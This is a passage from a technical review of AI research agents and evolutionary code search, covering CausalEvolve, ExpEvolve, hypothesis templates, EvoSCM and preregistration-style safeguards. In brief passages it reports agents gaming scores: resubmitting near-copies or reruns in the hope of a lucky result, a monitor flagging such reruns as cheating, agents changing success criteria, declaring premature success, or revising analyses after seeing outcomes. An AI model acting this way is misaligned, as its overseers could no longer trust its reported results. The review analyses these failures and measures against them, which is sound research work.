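| Matrix determinant | 0.521 | 0.567 | 0.532 | 0.568 |
| Autocorrelation inequality | 0.737 | 0.736 | 0.783 | 0.793 |
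| Circle packing | 2.479 | 2.456 | 2.456 | 2.476 |
| Competition maths (% correct) | 34.44 | 36.67 | 38.89 | 38.89 |

CausalEvolve had a higher mean than ShinkaEvolve on three of the four tasks. On circle packing, its mean was lower at all four checkpoints, with the largest gap, 2.106 against 2.342, at the first. This contradicts Chen and colleagues' claim that CausalEvolve did significantly better on average across all tasks and stages of the search. Its best seed on circle packing did beat ShinkaEvolve's best, by 2.564 to 2.500.

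The gain in competition maths is also small. The percentages are consistent with 30 questions per run, which would mean 35 correct answers out of 90 instead of 31. The search was optimising these scores, and Gideoni and colleagues found that selection on noise was a serious problem on this type of task. The results on the other two tasks look more solid. Nearly all of the gain on the determinant came from the outcome factors, and most of the gain on the inequality came from the code features, so each part helped on some tasks but not all.

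These results don't show that the factors were causes. Chen and colleagues measured success by the final score. They did not test whether adding a single feature with a high estimated effect to a set of programs raised their scores as predicted. CausalEvolve might also have done well because sorting by many different measures gives the model more varied examples. Comparing it with a version that uses arbitrary measures would help to separate these explanations.

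### Simple searches as a check

ShinkaEvolve may also be an easy system to beat, since Gideoni and colleagues' two simple methods often matched it on mathematical problems. The more successful one, sequential conditioned sampling, starts with a batch of independently written programs. Each prompt for the next batch includes three programs from the previous batch, with their scores. The method picks these at random from the programs that ran, regardless of score, and doesn't try to explain why any of them worked.

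The simple methods did well in other areas too. On ten problems from programming contests, with 50 programs per method, both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. On ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, on six. Independent sampling did so on only two, so seeing earlier programs probably helped there.

In the competitions, the model also needed more feedback than a score. First drafts almost never ran, because the data had quirks that the task description didn't mention, so Gideoni and colleagues let the model repair each program until it worked. This fits the large effect of traces in *Meta-Harness*. Reading a log should help a lot when it shows why a program failed, but the log may explain little when one valid circle packing is only slightly worse than another.

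The prompt can also distort a comparison between search systems. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for circle packing contains expert hints. The system reached its best known result in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with a plain description of the problem. Both simple methods did worse with the hints than without them. A system given better advice at the start can therefore seem to have learned more from its record of past attempts. Chen and colleagues' final circle-packing scores were also far below the 2.636 that ShinkaEvolve reached in Gideoni and colleagues' tests, which used other models and many more programs. Their comparison is therefore weak evidence of which system would win near the record score.

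### Reusing ideas instead of estimating causes

In October 2026, much of the same team published *ExpEvolve* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a successor to CausalEvolve that builds on sequential sampling and uses it as the main comparison. The method looks for "ideas", meaning properties that quite different programs can share, such as a way of constructing the solution. The team says it does not need to recover a causal graph.

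ExpEvolve finds ideas by looking for results it can't yet explain:

1. A language model labels every past program according to the ideas already in memory.
2. A simple statistical model uses these labels and the length of the code to predict which of two programs scored higher.
3. The system picks pairs with a large difference in score that this model ranks the wrong way round.
4. Another language model reads both programs and suggests ideas that might account for the difference.
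5. A suggestion enters the memory if at least five programs have the idea, at least five lack it, and the two groups' average scores are far enough apart.

Chen and colleagues state that this difference in averages is an association, because the search chose which programs to try. Passing the test only makes an idea eligible for further trials. In a trial, the system tells the model to use or avoid the idea in a new program, and compares the result with programs written in the same round without such an instruction. An idea-guided program with score $y$ receives $(y - \bar y)/s$, where $\bar y$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the comparison programs' scores.

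Comparing programs from the same round removes one confounder, the general rise in scores over the search, but leaves another. A prompt with an idea includes the best program so far and the best examples of that idea, while the comparison programs come from prompts with randomly chosen examples. An idea may therefore earn a high reward because its prompt contained better examples.

ExpEvolve also addresses a problem that arises when all the best programs share the same ideas. If every circle-packing program in the record uses the same starting arrangement and the same refinement step, no analysis of their scores can show which of the two matters. Chen and colleagues prove that an agent that keeps testing only such programs can remain stuck with the wrong choice no matter how many it runs. They use the same argument in their earlier theorem about test environments where two mechanisms can't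 be distinguished, but here the agent can distinguish the two by testing programs that have only one of them. When progress stalls, ExpEvolve looks for properties that at least 80% of the leading programs share and asks for programs that avoid them.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 11 mathematical tasks, with 200 programs per run and three seeds. With 20 rounds of 10 programs, its mean result was better than sequential sampling's on ten tasks and equal on the other. With 10 rounds of 20 programs, it was better on eight and equal on three. The largest gain was on the matrix determinant task, from 0.664 to 0.921 with 10-program rounds. Sequential sampling had a better mean than ShinkaEvolve on nine tasks with 10-program rounds and on all 11 with 20-program rounds, which supports Gideoni and colleagues' findings.

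They also gave an existing machine-learning agent a fixed record of 20 past attempts on each of six tasks, and let it continue for 50 more evaluations with or without ExpEvolve. The version with ExpEvolve had a higher mean score on all six tasks. This is a better test of how well a system learns from its record, because both versions started with the same record.

These results are stronger than CausalEvolve's, but Chen and colleagues matched the methods only on the number of programs evaluated. ExpEvolve also makes many additional calls to language models to label programs and propose ideas. These calls hardly matter if each evaluation takes hours of training, but they could matter when checking a solution takes seconds. For this reason, Gideoni and colleagues gave their methods the same monetary budget on the mathematical problems.

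It is also unclear how much the particular ideas contributed. The ideas predicted which of two past programs had scored higher in 79% to 99% of cases, depending on the task, but a feature of a program can predict its score without affecting it. In one run that Chen and colleagues describe in detail, 92 of the 200 programs followed an idea and produced six of the 11 new records, while the other 108 produced five. All six came from two instructions. Either the ideas in those instructions were better or the search was lucky with them. One way to find out would be to give the same kind of instructions with ideas picked at random.

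## Writing down the mechanism and the prediction before the run

CausalEvolve and ExpEvolve look for explanations in scores they already have. An agent can also write its explanation down before the run, and some research loops require this. A complete entry has a hypothesis, a mechanism, a numerical prediction and a falsifier. For the shorter attention window in autoresearch, it might read:

- Hypothesis: a shorter window will lower `val_bpb`.
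- Mechanism: the program runs faster, so the model trains on more text in five minutes.
- Prediction: the model will get through about 20% more tokens, but after the same number of tokens as before it will score 0.990 or slightly worse.
- Falsifier: a score below 0.988 after the same number of tokens.

If that test gives 0.987, the agent has to give up the claim that speed explains the whole gain. Without the entry, it could have written afterwards that a shorter window helps the model concentrate on nearby words, and the same result would have looked like a success.

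*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), which is about studies of agents rather than by them, lists other habits that committing in advance guards against, such as switching outcomes or reporting only some results. According to *FARS* (2026), which describes an automated research system, a research agent with a plan of experiments may likewise change the success criteria or declare success on incomplete results. The entry therefore helps only if the agent can't edit it later.

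### Safe predictions and empty hypotheses

A prediction can be written in advance and still be nearly worthless. Let $H$ be the agent's hypothesis, $R$ a rival explanation, and $E$ the event that the prediction comes true. Then

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(R \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid R)} \cdot \frac{P(H)}{P(R)}.$$

Suppose the hypothesis and its rival are the only candidate explanations and start out equally likely. A safe prediction, such as "the score will change by less than 5%", might have a probability of 95% under the hypothesis and 90% under the rival. If it succeeds, the probability of the hypothesis rises from 50% to 51%. A riskier prediction might have a probability of 60% under the hypothesis and 10% under the rival. If it succeeds, the probability of the hypothesis rises to 86%, and if it fails, the probability falls to 31%.

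A template can require a numerical prediction, but it can't easily ensure that the prediction is risky. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, reports that checks for testability tend to assess surface form, such as whether a hypothesis is specific and falsifiable in principle. Some hypotheses therefore sound scientific but don't imply any particular experiment.

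### The aerospace-control agent

*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (Jain and Linares, 2026) describes one of the stricter templates. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 tunes the training of small neural networks that steer a simulated spacecraft. The networks learn by copying an expert program that calculates the optimal thrust. In the rendezvous task, the score is the average distance from the target at the end of the flight, so lower is better.

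The agent can propose an experiment only by filling in a form with six fields. The entries below are invented, but they use settings the agent could change.

| Required field | Example |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A wider network will end the flight closer to the target. |
| Settings to change | `HIDDEN_DIM = 512` (now 256) |
| Part of the search space | Architecture |
| Expected mechanism | The narrow network is too small to copy the expert's thrust accurately, and its errors add up during the flight. |
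| Comparison with the best result so far | The best is 0.40 m, and this should reach about 0.25 m. |
| Kill criterion | A distance above 0.36 m counts against the idea. |

The kill criterion can falsify the claim that the change helps, but not the proposed mechanism. The wider network might do better only because it learns faster, and it would still pass the test. Training the narrow network for twice as long would help separate these explanations. If the network is too small, its distance should stay near 0.40 m, and if it is only slow to learn, the distance should fall. The form doesn't require a prediction of this kind.

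The loop also makes little use of the predictions it collects. After each run, the program labels the experiment "confirmed" if its score beat the previous best by more than the noise, so an experiment can be confirmed even if its stated mechanism is wrong. In the reported runs, Jain and Linares also reduced the history the agent saw to settings and scores, so that it could not copy a known answer. This would have removed its earlier hypotheses and kill criteria too.

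Other rules in the program probably did more to prevent false claims of success. The program rejects any configuration the agent has already tried, so the agent can't resubmit one in the hope of getting a better score by chance. The program also accepts a claim of success only if the score has reached the target.

In the rendezvous task, the agent ran 57 experiments and reduced the distance from about 16 m to 0.094 m. Jain and Linares then retrained the leading configurations with ten new seeds and chose the more reliable one, which averaged 0.101 m. The best of 60 random configurations reached 0.635 m. Jain and Linares call this comparison suggestive, because the agent used longer training runs than any in the random search.

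In the second task, the spacecraft had to dock without entering a forbidden zone. The agent's chosen configuration scored 0.38 on average, and the spacecraft stayed out of the zone with all ten seeds. Random search scored 6.46 at best, and none of its 24 configurations met the requirements. More than half of them had a safety filter turned off, and the spacecraft entered the zone in every one of those. The agent started with the filter on and only had to keep it on, but the random configurations with the filter on didn't learn to dock either.

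Comparing the agent with random search can't show what the form contributed, because random search also lacks a language model and ignores its past results. The useful comparison would be with the same agent without the form. Jain and Linares also ran only one search per task.

Their best evidence about causes came from an ablation after the search, in which they reset each changed setting to its default. In the docking task, only the number of expert demonstrations and the length of training clearly mattered, and a recipe with just those two changes still met the target. More data and longer training are obvious things to try, so the task may not have demanded much causal insight. In the rendezvous task, resetting any one of four settings had no clear effect, but resetting all four nearly doubled the error, which shows that testing one setting at a time can miss combined effects.

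### One change at a time for ten weeks

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes a single agent's work over about 100 experiments and 2,400 hours of processor time. The agent was designing an unusual image classifier that compares channels (the different features the network computes) instead of positions in the image.

Each hypothesis was supposed to change a single variable. Before the run, the agent wrote down its motivation, any published basis for the idea, the exact change and the expected cost. Afterwards it added the result and a short interpretation. As in Karpathy's loop, it kept the change only if the score improved. The log had no field for a numerical prediction or for a result that would disprove the hypothesis, so the agent could choose its interpretation after seeing the result. For example, it found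 twice that splitting the attention mechanism into several parts lowered accuracy, and attributed this to each part having too little information to compare channels. That may be right, but the agent based the explanation on the same two results it was explaining.

The first 42 experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes.

| Experiments | Share kept | Average gain of the kept changes |
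|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 67% | 5.71 points |
| 7–13 | 71% | 0.32 points |
| 14–42 | 21% | 0.17 points |

The first change accounted for 21.4 of the 26.9 points gained on CIFAR-10. In the later phases, the agent kept 38%, 32% and 12% of its changes.

Some of the kept changes were probably noise. Five of the 15 in the first phase gained 0.05 points or less, which corresponds to between one and five images in CIFAR-10's standard 10,000-image test set. Changing one variable at a time makes a result easier to interpret but not more reliable.

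The agent's choices are better evidence that it had become timid than its shrinking gains, because any search uses up the easy improvements first. In the second and third phases, it always built on the current best version and never returned to an abandoned one. After a bold idea failed, it made small changes for several turns, even when its instructions allowed another bold attempt. Near the end, after one success, it tried five variations of the same component, and all of them failed. During this stretch it repeatedly wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but then proposed another variation.

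Safdar and Saadeldin blame this drift mainly on the keep-or-revert rule, which makes the search greedy hill climbing regardless of what the agent would otherwise do. The rule also prevents the agent from combining two ideas that failed separately. They attribute the retreat after failed bold attempts to the agent itself.

The argument about the rule is convincing in principle, but the evidence for it is indirect. Safdar and Saadeldin mainly observed that the share of experiments that changed the code, rather than just a setting, rose from 5% to 76% when they gave the agent access to research papers, told it that it could change the code, and told it to justify its ideas with published work. The keep-or-revert rule stayed the same, so the jump shows that tools and instructions matter, but not that the rule caused the drift. They call their division of blame qualitative and suggest testing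 it with several kinds of loop.

The run also shows how requiring a mechanism in the log could have helped. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by 0.68 points when the agent turned off Mixup and CutMix, two methods that blend training images, though this entry changed more than one thing. With a larger model and 100 classes, adding mild Mixup raised accuracy by 0.77 points. The agent kept its old settings on the new task until a person told it to retune them. If it had written that blending hurts because ten classes are easy to learn without it, the move to 100 classes would have been a clear reason to test the setting again. Safdar and Saadeldin recommend recording the conditions under which each finding held.

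### A bank of hypotheses with confidence levels

*Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (Koo, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tests HypoExplore, a system that designs image classifiers. HypoExplore keeps its hypotheses and uses them to choose experiments. Every hypothesis follows a template: IF a design choice IN a setting, THEN a predicted effect, BECAUSE of a mechanism, DISPROVED IF a certain result occurs. A language model checks each hypothesis against seven requirements, including a mechanism, an expected effect size and a test that needs only one change.

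A hypothesis starts with a confidence $c$ of 0.5. After an experiment, language models judge whether the result supports or contradicts it, and how strongly, on a scale $w$ from 0 to 1. The confidence then changes to

$$c + 0.2\,w\,(1 - c) \quad \text{or} \quad c - 0.2\,w\,c.$$

For its next experiments, the system picks some hypotheses with a good record and some whose confidence is close to 0.5.

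These rules make the falsifier much weaker than its wording suggests. A hypothesis counts as refuted when its confidence falls below 0.25. From a starting confidence of 0.5, four full-strength contradictions in a row lower it to 0.40, 0.32, 0.256 and 0.205, so meeting the DISPROVED IF condition three times is not enough to refute the hypothesis. This caution makes sense when single runs are noisy. But after 50 rounds, the bank held 117 hypotheses, with 19 confirmed, 95 uncertain and only three refuted.

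Koo and colleagues checked the confidence levels by counting how often hypotheses at each level correctly predicted whether accuracy would rise or fall. The predictions were right 58% of the time when confidence was below 0.5, 65% when it was from 0.5 to 0.75, and 80% when it was above 0.75. The researchers compare these figures with 50% for guessing, but in another count from the same study, about 62% of the experiments that applied a hypothesis improved accuracy. Always predicting an improvement would therefore have done about as well as the lower two groups. Only the top group clearly did better, and it contained just 30 predictions. None of these figures measures whether the BECAUSE part of a hypothesis was correct.

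The best model shows how much a written mechanism can differ from the program. The idea was to add a few "global shape tokens", learned vectors that collect information from the whole image and send it back to every location, so that the network would rely less on texture. The parent program, an unusual design based on simulated particles, was about 57% accurate, and the new program reached 94.11%.

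However, the published code contains no particles. It implements a small residual network, a standard type of image classifier, with the tokens added. The tokens don't collect anything from the image either. Each image location looks up the learned vector it most resembles and adds a transformed copy of it. The last stage has only one vector, so every location adds the same thing.

The standard network is therefore a much more likely cause of the jump than the tokens. ResNet-18, a larger network of the same type, gets 95.4% in Koo and colleagues' comparison. The code allows zero tokens, so one run of at most 30 minutes could show how much the tokens contribute. Koo and colleagues still present the token hypothesis as one of the system's notable confirmed findings, although its confidence was 0.601, with three results for it and two against.

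They also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Without the bank and the selection of hypotheses, the search improved faster at first but stalled well below 94.11%. A version that kept the bank but did not use it to choose experiments made steady but limited progress. This suggests that a record of hypotheses is more useful when it guides the search.

The result of one search can depend heavily on a single jump, though. The full system went from 81.28% to 93.57% in three rounds, and in a separate run with a different language model, the winning design went from 28.3% to 94.9% in one step. Anyone comparing single searches could easily mistake such a jump for the effect of the bank. The ablation also removed the bank and the selection together, and no version kept the bank but dropped the mechanisms and falsifiers from its entries.

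### Freezing the method instead of the prediction

Checking the description against the code would probably have caught the missing particles. Chen and colleagues used this kind of check in their study of agents that reduce bad behaviour in small models. Before training, each agent wrote a short paper without results, covering the motivation, related work, training objective, data and settings. The system froze this text and attached it to the result. A monitor compared the text with the code and rejected the method if the two differed in substance or if the text left out an important detail. Any edit to the code required a new approval.

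The frozen text stops an agent from changing its account of what it tried or why. But it is a weaker commitment than a prediction because it fixes the method but not the expected outcome. If an agent freezes a detailed description of a new training objective and the score then falls, the result may not contradict anything the agent wrote.

Freezing the method also did little to prevent selection on noise. Of the 39 methods the monitor flagged for cheating, 26 were reruns of the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. An accurate description of the method doesn't prevent this, because it can stay the same for every rerun. Requiring a written prediction would at least have made the agent say whether it expected an improvement, but limiting repeated submissions would have addressed the problem more directly.

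### Does the writing itself help?

Instructions about how to do research often change what an agent writes more than what it achieves. In the fire-model study, Srinivasan and Paragiri added an instruction to draw on mechanisms from other fields. The agent began combining mechanisms earlier, but it still stopped after one shallow pass, and the final results were no better. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes the Arcadia Impact runs, in which every submission included a hypothesis. Agents still resubmitted near-copies hoping to get lucky, in one task even after the staff asked for good science.

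Neither case directly tests written predictions. The fire-model paragraph contained no request for predictions, and Arcadia Impact's agents still had their original instruction to maximise the score. But both suggest that a template will have little effect if nothing in the loop depends on what the agent writes in it.

Safdar and Saadeldin came closest to testing whether writing down the mechanism and prediction helps on its own. They briefly removed their log template to save tokens and say that the agent's decisions became measurably worse, but they give no figures. The template also served as the agent's memory, so the decisions may have worsened because the agent lost that memory.

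In *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), a system that produces research papers, removing a debate between agents lowered the quality score by 1.37 points over ten topics, more than removing any other part. One of the debating agents filters out infeasible hypotheses, and another challenges weak findings. The result is evidence for criticising hypotheses, but an agent could do that without writing down a prediction. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of removing the shared forum, literature review and internet access from their system, but did not test removing the frozen papers.

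None of these studies separates the effect of writing down a hypothesis from the effects of the rest of the system. Researchers could test this by giving the same agent the same tools and budget under three conditions. In the first, the agent fills in the mechanism, prediction and falsifier before each run. In the second, it fills in the same fields after seeing the result. Comparing these two would show whether committing in advance matters or only the extra thinking. In the third, the agent keeps a plain log of changes and scores. In a further version, the program could compare each result with the falsifier and, when they match, make the agent abandon or revise the hypothesis.

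Such a study would need many searches if it measured only the final score. If autoresearch results vary between searches as much as they did for Ferreira and colleagues, with a standard deviation of about 0.0025, an 80% chance of detecting an average improvement of 0.003 requires about 11 day-long searches per condition, and an improvement of 0.001 requires about 98. Checking the predictions themselves would need fewer searches, since each search produces dozens of them.

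## Choosing experiments that separate rival explanations

Writing a prediction down in advance doesn't help much if every explanation predicts the same result. An agent that wants to know why a change works should run the experiment where the remaining explanations' predictions differ most, allowing for noise and cost. An ordinary research loop instead runs the experiment that seems most likely to raise the score, which is often a different one.

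In the earlier example, a shorter attention window improved `val_bpb` from 0.990 to 0.985. Suppose the agent still has two explanations, faster training and better learning per token, and is considering two experiments. The numbers are invented.

| Next experiment | Predicted score if speed is the cause | Predicted score if better learning is the cause | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten the window again | 0.982 | 0.981 | 5 minutes |
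| Keep the window, but train on the original number of tokens | 0.990 | 0.986 | 4 minutes |

An agent optimizing only for its score would shorten the window again, because both explanations predict that doing so would set a new record. For the same reason, the result would provide almost no evidence about which explanation is correct.

To measure the difference, let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the two predictions and $\sigma$ the standard deviation between repeated runs. If the explanation that predicts $m_1$ is true, a result $y$ favours it by a log likelihood ratio of

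$$\frac{(y-m_2)^2-(y-m_1)^2}{2\sigma^2}, \quad\text{which averages}\quad \frac{n\,(m_1-m_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

over $n$ runs. With $\sigma = 0.002$, one run of the first experiment gives an average of 0.125, which multiplies the odds by about 1.1. One run of the equal-token experiment gives 2, which multiplies them by about 7. The agent would have to run the first experiment 16 times, for 80 minutes, to learn as much. Because the difference enters as a square, doubling it is worth as much as running the experiment four times as often.

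With more than two explanations, the agent can choose the experiment $e$ that maximises

$$\frac{1}{c(e)}\left[H(\pi) - \sum_r P(r \mid e)\, H(\pi \mid r, e)\right].$$

Here $\pi$ holds the current probabilities of the explanations, $c(e)$ is the cost, $r$ runs over the possible results, and the entropy $H(\pi) = -\sum_k \pi_k \ln \pi_k$ measures how uncertain the agent is. The bracket is the uncertainty the agent expects the experiment to remove. The idea is much older than AI agents. *EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system built around it, cites work by Dennis Lindley from 1956 and by George Box and William Hill from 1967.

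The rule compares only the explanations the agent has thought of. If all of them are wrong, a decisive experiment can still make one look almost certain.

### Two changes and their combination

The simplest design that separates explanations of two changes is a two-by-two factorial experiment, which tests every combination of them. Suppose the average validation losses are:

| | Without B | With B |
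|---|---|---|
| Without A | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| With A | 0.992 | 0.980 |

Change A alone gains 0.008 and change B alone gains 0.005. If the gains simply added up, both together would give 0.987. The actual loss is lower, and the difference is the interaction:

$$0.980 - 0.992 - 0.995 + 1.000 = -0.007.$$

Running both changes together can separate several explanations. If A and B work through unrelated mechanisms, the loss should be close to 0.987. If both help by saving the same wasted time, the loss should be higher, because the program can save that time only once. A loss of 0.980 suggests that one change makes the other more useful. For example, A might speed up training while B adds a component that needs many updates before it lowers the loss.

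As Zanolini and Le found, an interaction is hard to measure. It combines four cell averages, so if repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.003 and each cell has $n$ runs, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{4}\times\frac{0.003}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{0.006}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With one run per cell, the standard error of the interaction is 0.006, nearly as large as the interaction itself. With three runs per cell, it falls to 0.0035, and the interaction just reaches two standard errors. That takes 12 runs, or an hour in autoresearch. Even then, the estimate has only about an even chance of exceeding the two-standard-error threshold. Raising that chance to 80% takes about six runs per cell.

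A loop that makes one change at a time would probably still find the best program here. It would keep A, which scores 0.992, then add B and reach 0.980. But it would log a gain of 0.008 for A and 0.012 for B. If it tried B first, it would log 0.005 for B and 0.015 for A. Neither log shows that 0.007 of the total gain came from combining the two. An agent that read the first log might conclude that B is the better change and apply it to another program without A, where it could bring less than half the expected gain.

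The order also affects which changes survive. If the loop compares single runs, B looks worse than the original program about 12% of the time, but B almost never looks worse once A is in place. And if A alone were slightly harmful, the loop would revert it and might never try the combination. Safdar and Saadeldin pointed out this weakness of the keep-or-revert rule.

The factorial design also uses its runs efficiently. With 12 runs, it measures the average effect of A with a standard error of 0.0017, because every run counts towards the estimate. Testing the original, A and B separately, with four runs each, gives a standard error of 0.0021 and no information about the interaction. But the number of combinations doubles with every added change. Ten changes have 1,024 combinations, which would take 85 hours at one five-minute run each. An explanation can help by indicating which few changes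 are expected to interact.

### EvoSCM

EvoSCM applies the principle to whole causal models. Its agent keeps a population of structural causal models of the same system, six in the main physics tests. Each one has its own graph, hidden variables, equations and parameters, so it predicts a definite result for any intervention. A round of research goes as follows:

1. For each model, the agent infers which values of the hidden variables would best explain the results so far.
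2. It chooses the intervention for which the models' predictions differ most.
3. It records every model's prediction and then runs the experiment.
4. It compares the predictions with the result and sums up the errors in correction rules, for example that a model overestimates the force at medium distances.
5. It edits the models to follow these rules. It can change a parameter, an equation, a hidden variable or an arrow in the graph, and it prefers the smallest change that works.
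6. It checks the edited models against all earlier experiments and discards any that contradict them.

In one simulated world, the agent had worked out how a force fades with distance, but its remaining models disagreed about the force at very short distances. They predicted the same accelerations far away, but their predictions differed by a factor of 2.39 at a distance of 0.01. The agent chose to test that distance, using two simulated runs, rather than scan several distances, which would have taken four runs and was expected to provide less information. One model's prediction missed the result by 4.1 standard deviations and the other's by 12.0. This strongly favours the first model, although a miss of 4.1 standard deviations suggests it was not quite right either.

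Zhao and colleagues tested the system on 22 simulated worlds with invented physical laws, 45 simulated gene networks and 14 problems in materials design. They compared it with each benchmark's own agent and with four other ways of improving that agent, such as rewriting its prompt or giving it a memory of past reasoning.

In the physics worlds, with GPT-5.5 as the language model, EvoSCM raised the score for explaining the mechanism from 51.6% to 75.1%. It also cut the prediction error by a factor of about 100 and used about a quarter fewer simulated runs. It solved 14 of the 22 worlds in at least one of five attempts, while the original agent and the four other methods each solved at most six. With the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, EvoSCM solved 16 worlds and the original agent solved 14, so the method may help better models less.

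For the gene networks, the agent had to find out which genes regulate which. Using a small Qwen model, EvoSCM recovered the entire network in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for the original agent and 36% for the best of the other methods. Some of the hardest networks can be identified only by changing several genes at once. A factorial experiment includes the cell with both changes for the same reason. EvoSCM recovered 71% of the networks that require changing several genes, compared with 18% for the original agent.

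It also found suitable materials more often than the other methods on all 14 design problems. However, that result measures the quality of the materials and is little evidence of whether the explanations were correct.

To find out which parts mattered, Zhao and colleagues removed them one at a time in the physics tests.

| Version | Explanation score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Full EvoSCM | 75.1% | 0.0003 |
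| Free rewriting of the models instead of set edits | 70.7% | 0.0005 |
| No check against earlier experiments | 67.1% | 0.0009 |
| No predictions before the experiment | 63.5% | 0.0048 |
| One causal model instead of six | 63.3% | 0.0068 |
| Hypotheses in ordinary text | 48.2% | 0.0782 |
| Random experiments | 47.5% | 0.1050 |
| Original agent | 51.6% | 0.0283 |

Choosing experiments at random lowered the score the most, but this drop overstates the value of choosing experiments on which the models disagree. The original agent didn't choose at random either, and it outperformed the version that did. The version with a single causal model is a more useful comparison, since it had no rival models to separate and still scored 63.3%. Keeping several models and choosing experiments that separate them therefore seems to add about 12 points, though some of that gain may come simply from having more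 models to fall back on.

The version without advance predictions comes closer to testing whether commitment matters than any of the systems with written templates. The agent in this version saw each result before forming its explanation, and its prediction error was 17 times higher. Zhao and colleagues believe the language model adapted its account to the result. They may be right, since a fixed set of equations would give the same prediction before or after the experiment. But the step that revises the models also uses the list of failed predictions, so the error may have been higher because this version had no such list.

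All of these tests ran in simulators, where noise can be very low. For one gene network, the final model's squared error was about $3 \times 10^{-27}$, which would be impossible with results as variable as those of autoresearch. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tried noisy or expensive experiments. In a real research loop, the agent would also have to check whether two predictions differ by more than the noise, and late in a search they often won't.

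### When the model answers its own questions

In EvoSCM, a language model both proposes and judges the hypotheses. In *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, Roy and Parbhoo (2026) use an ordinary program to judge them instead. Their main test, Corr2Cause, describes in words which variables correlate and which are independent. The task is to decide whether a causal claim follows, such as that A and B have a common effect.

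The language model first proposes eight possible causal graphs, which start out equally likely. The program then looks for a simple question on which the graphs disagree, always of the form "does this variable change if we set that one?" It picks the question with the highest expected information gain, asks the model three times and takes the majority answer. Then it updates the probability $\pi_k$ of each graph:

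$$\pi_k \;\propto\; \pi_k \times \begin{cases} 0.9 & \text{if graph } k \text{ implies that answer,} \\ 0.1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the first question splits the eight graphs evenly, the probability of each of the four that fit the answer rises from 12.5% to 22.5%, and that of each of the others falls to 2.5%. The program stops when one graph passes 99%, or after 20 rounds. The model answers only small questions and never chooses between the graphs.

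With this method, the small model LLaMA-7B improved from an F1 score of 26.8 to 72.6 without any training. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and 100 is perfect. A much stronger model, GLM-5.1, improved from 34.2 to 93.2, slightly above the 92.0 of a LLaMA-7B model that other researchers had trained on about 200,000 examples of the task.

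Since the model did not change, the procedure must have caused the improvement. But the procedure also lets the model answer up to 60 small questions instead of one large one. Roy and Parbhoo compared the procedure with asking the original question directly, not with choosing the small questions at random. Their results therefore support breaking the problem into parts, but don't show how much the choice of questions contributed.

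Roy and Parbhoo argue that the model's answers are equivalent to experiments as long as the model is right more often than not. This is hard to accept, because nobody intervenes on any of the variables. The model answers from the same list of correlations it had at the start, and general knowledge doesn't help because the variables have names like A and B.

The graphs A → B → C and A ← B → C imply the same pattern of correlations. Setting A in a real system would separate them, because B would change only if the first graph were true. The language model can only guess between them, because its answer depends on a text that would be identical in both cases. A correct update would therefore leave the odds unchanged, but the program shifts them by a factor of nine. If the model tends to make the same guess, repeating the question raises the probability the program assigns to that graph without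 adding any evidence.

On the benchmark, a claim counts as true only if it holds in every graph that fits the correlations. An agent that settles on one of several equally good graphs may therefore answer wrongly by accepting a claim that is false in the others.

Before an agent uses an hour of computing time, questions of this kind can help it work out what it already has evidence for, but they can't replace the run that produces new evidence. A research loop could keep the outside program and its updates but get the answers from real experiments, with a measured noise level instead of the assumed 10%. Roy and Parbhoo also report a large advantage on graphs with up to 24 variables, but the correct answer to every question in that test is "no", so a program that always answered "no" would get a perfect score.

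### Fixing the analysis before the results arrive

An agent that decides how to analyse an experiment after seeing the results can draw the wrong conclusion, even if the experiment was well chosen. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in randomised experiments, where chance decides which people or products receive a treatment. The agent tries to estimate the treatment's effect as precisely as possible by writing programs that predict the outcomes from earlier records, such as a customer's orders in the past 90 days. Accurate predictions remove some of the variation between customers that would otherwise obscure the effect.

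An agent could try many programs on the same outcomes and choose which analysis to report based on the results. In the study Lock Before Reveal, the agent splits the experiment into batches and fixes its analysis of each batch before seeing who received the treatment and what happened. Each batch's results then count towards the final estimate, and the agent may use them to improve its analysis of later batches only.

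The reason this works is a short calculation. Let $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ be a customer's outcomes with and without the treatment, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ the program's predictions of them. Let $A$ be 1 if the customer received the treatment and 0 otherwise, each with probability one half, and let $Y$ be the observed outcome. The customer contributes

$$\psi = \mu_1 - \mu_0 + 2A\,(Y - \mu_1) - 2(1 - A)(Y - \mu_0)$$

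to the estimate. Averaging over the two equally likely values of $A$ gives

$$\mu_1 - \mu_0 + [Y(1) - \mu_1] - [Y(0) - \mu_0] = Y(1) - Y(0).$$

The predictions cancel, so a bad program makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. This requires $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ to be the same whichever way the coin fell. An agent that changes its program after seeing $A$ and $Y$ violates this condition.

He and colleagues tested the rule on records from real databases, to which they added randomly assigned treatments with a known effect. In one set of tests the treatment had no effect, so every significant result was a false positive, and a correct analysis should have produced one 5% of the time. Eleven language models each analysed 240 such experiments. When they could revise the analysis after seeing the results, 11.1% of their reports were false positives. The rate was 6.8% under Lock Before Reveal,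 about the same as the 7.5% for each model's first program, which involved no search.

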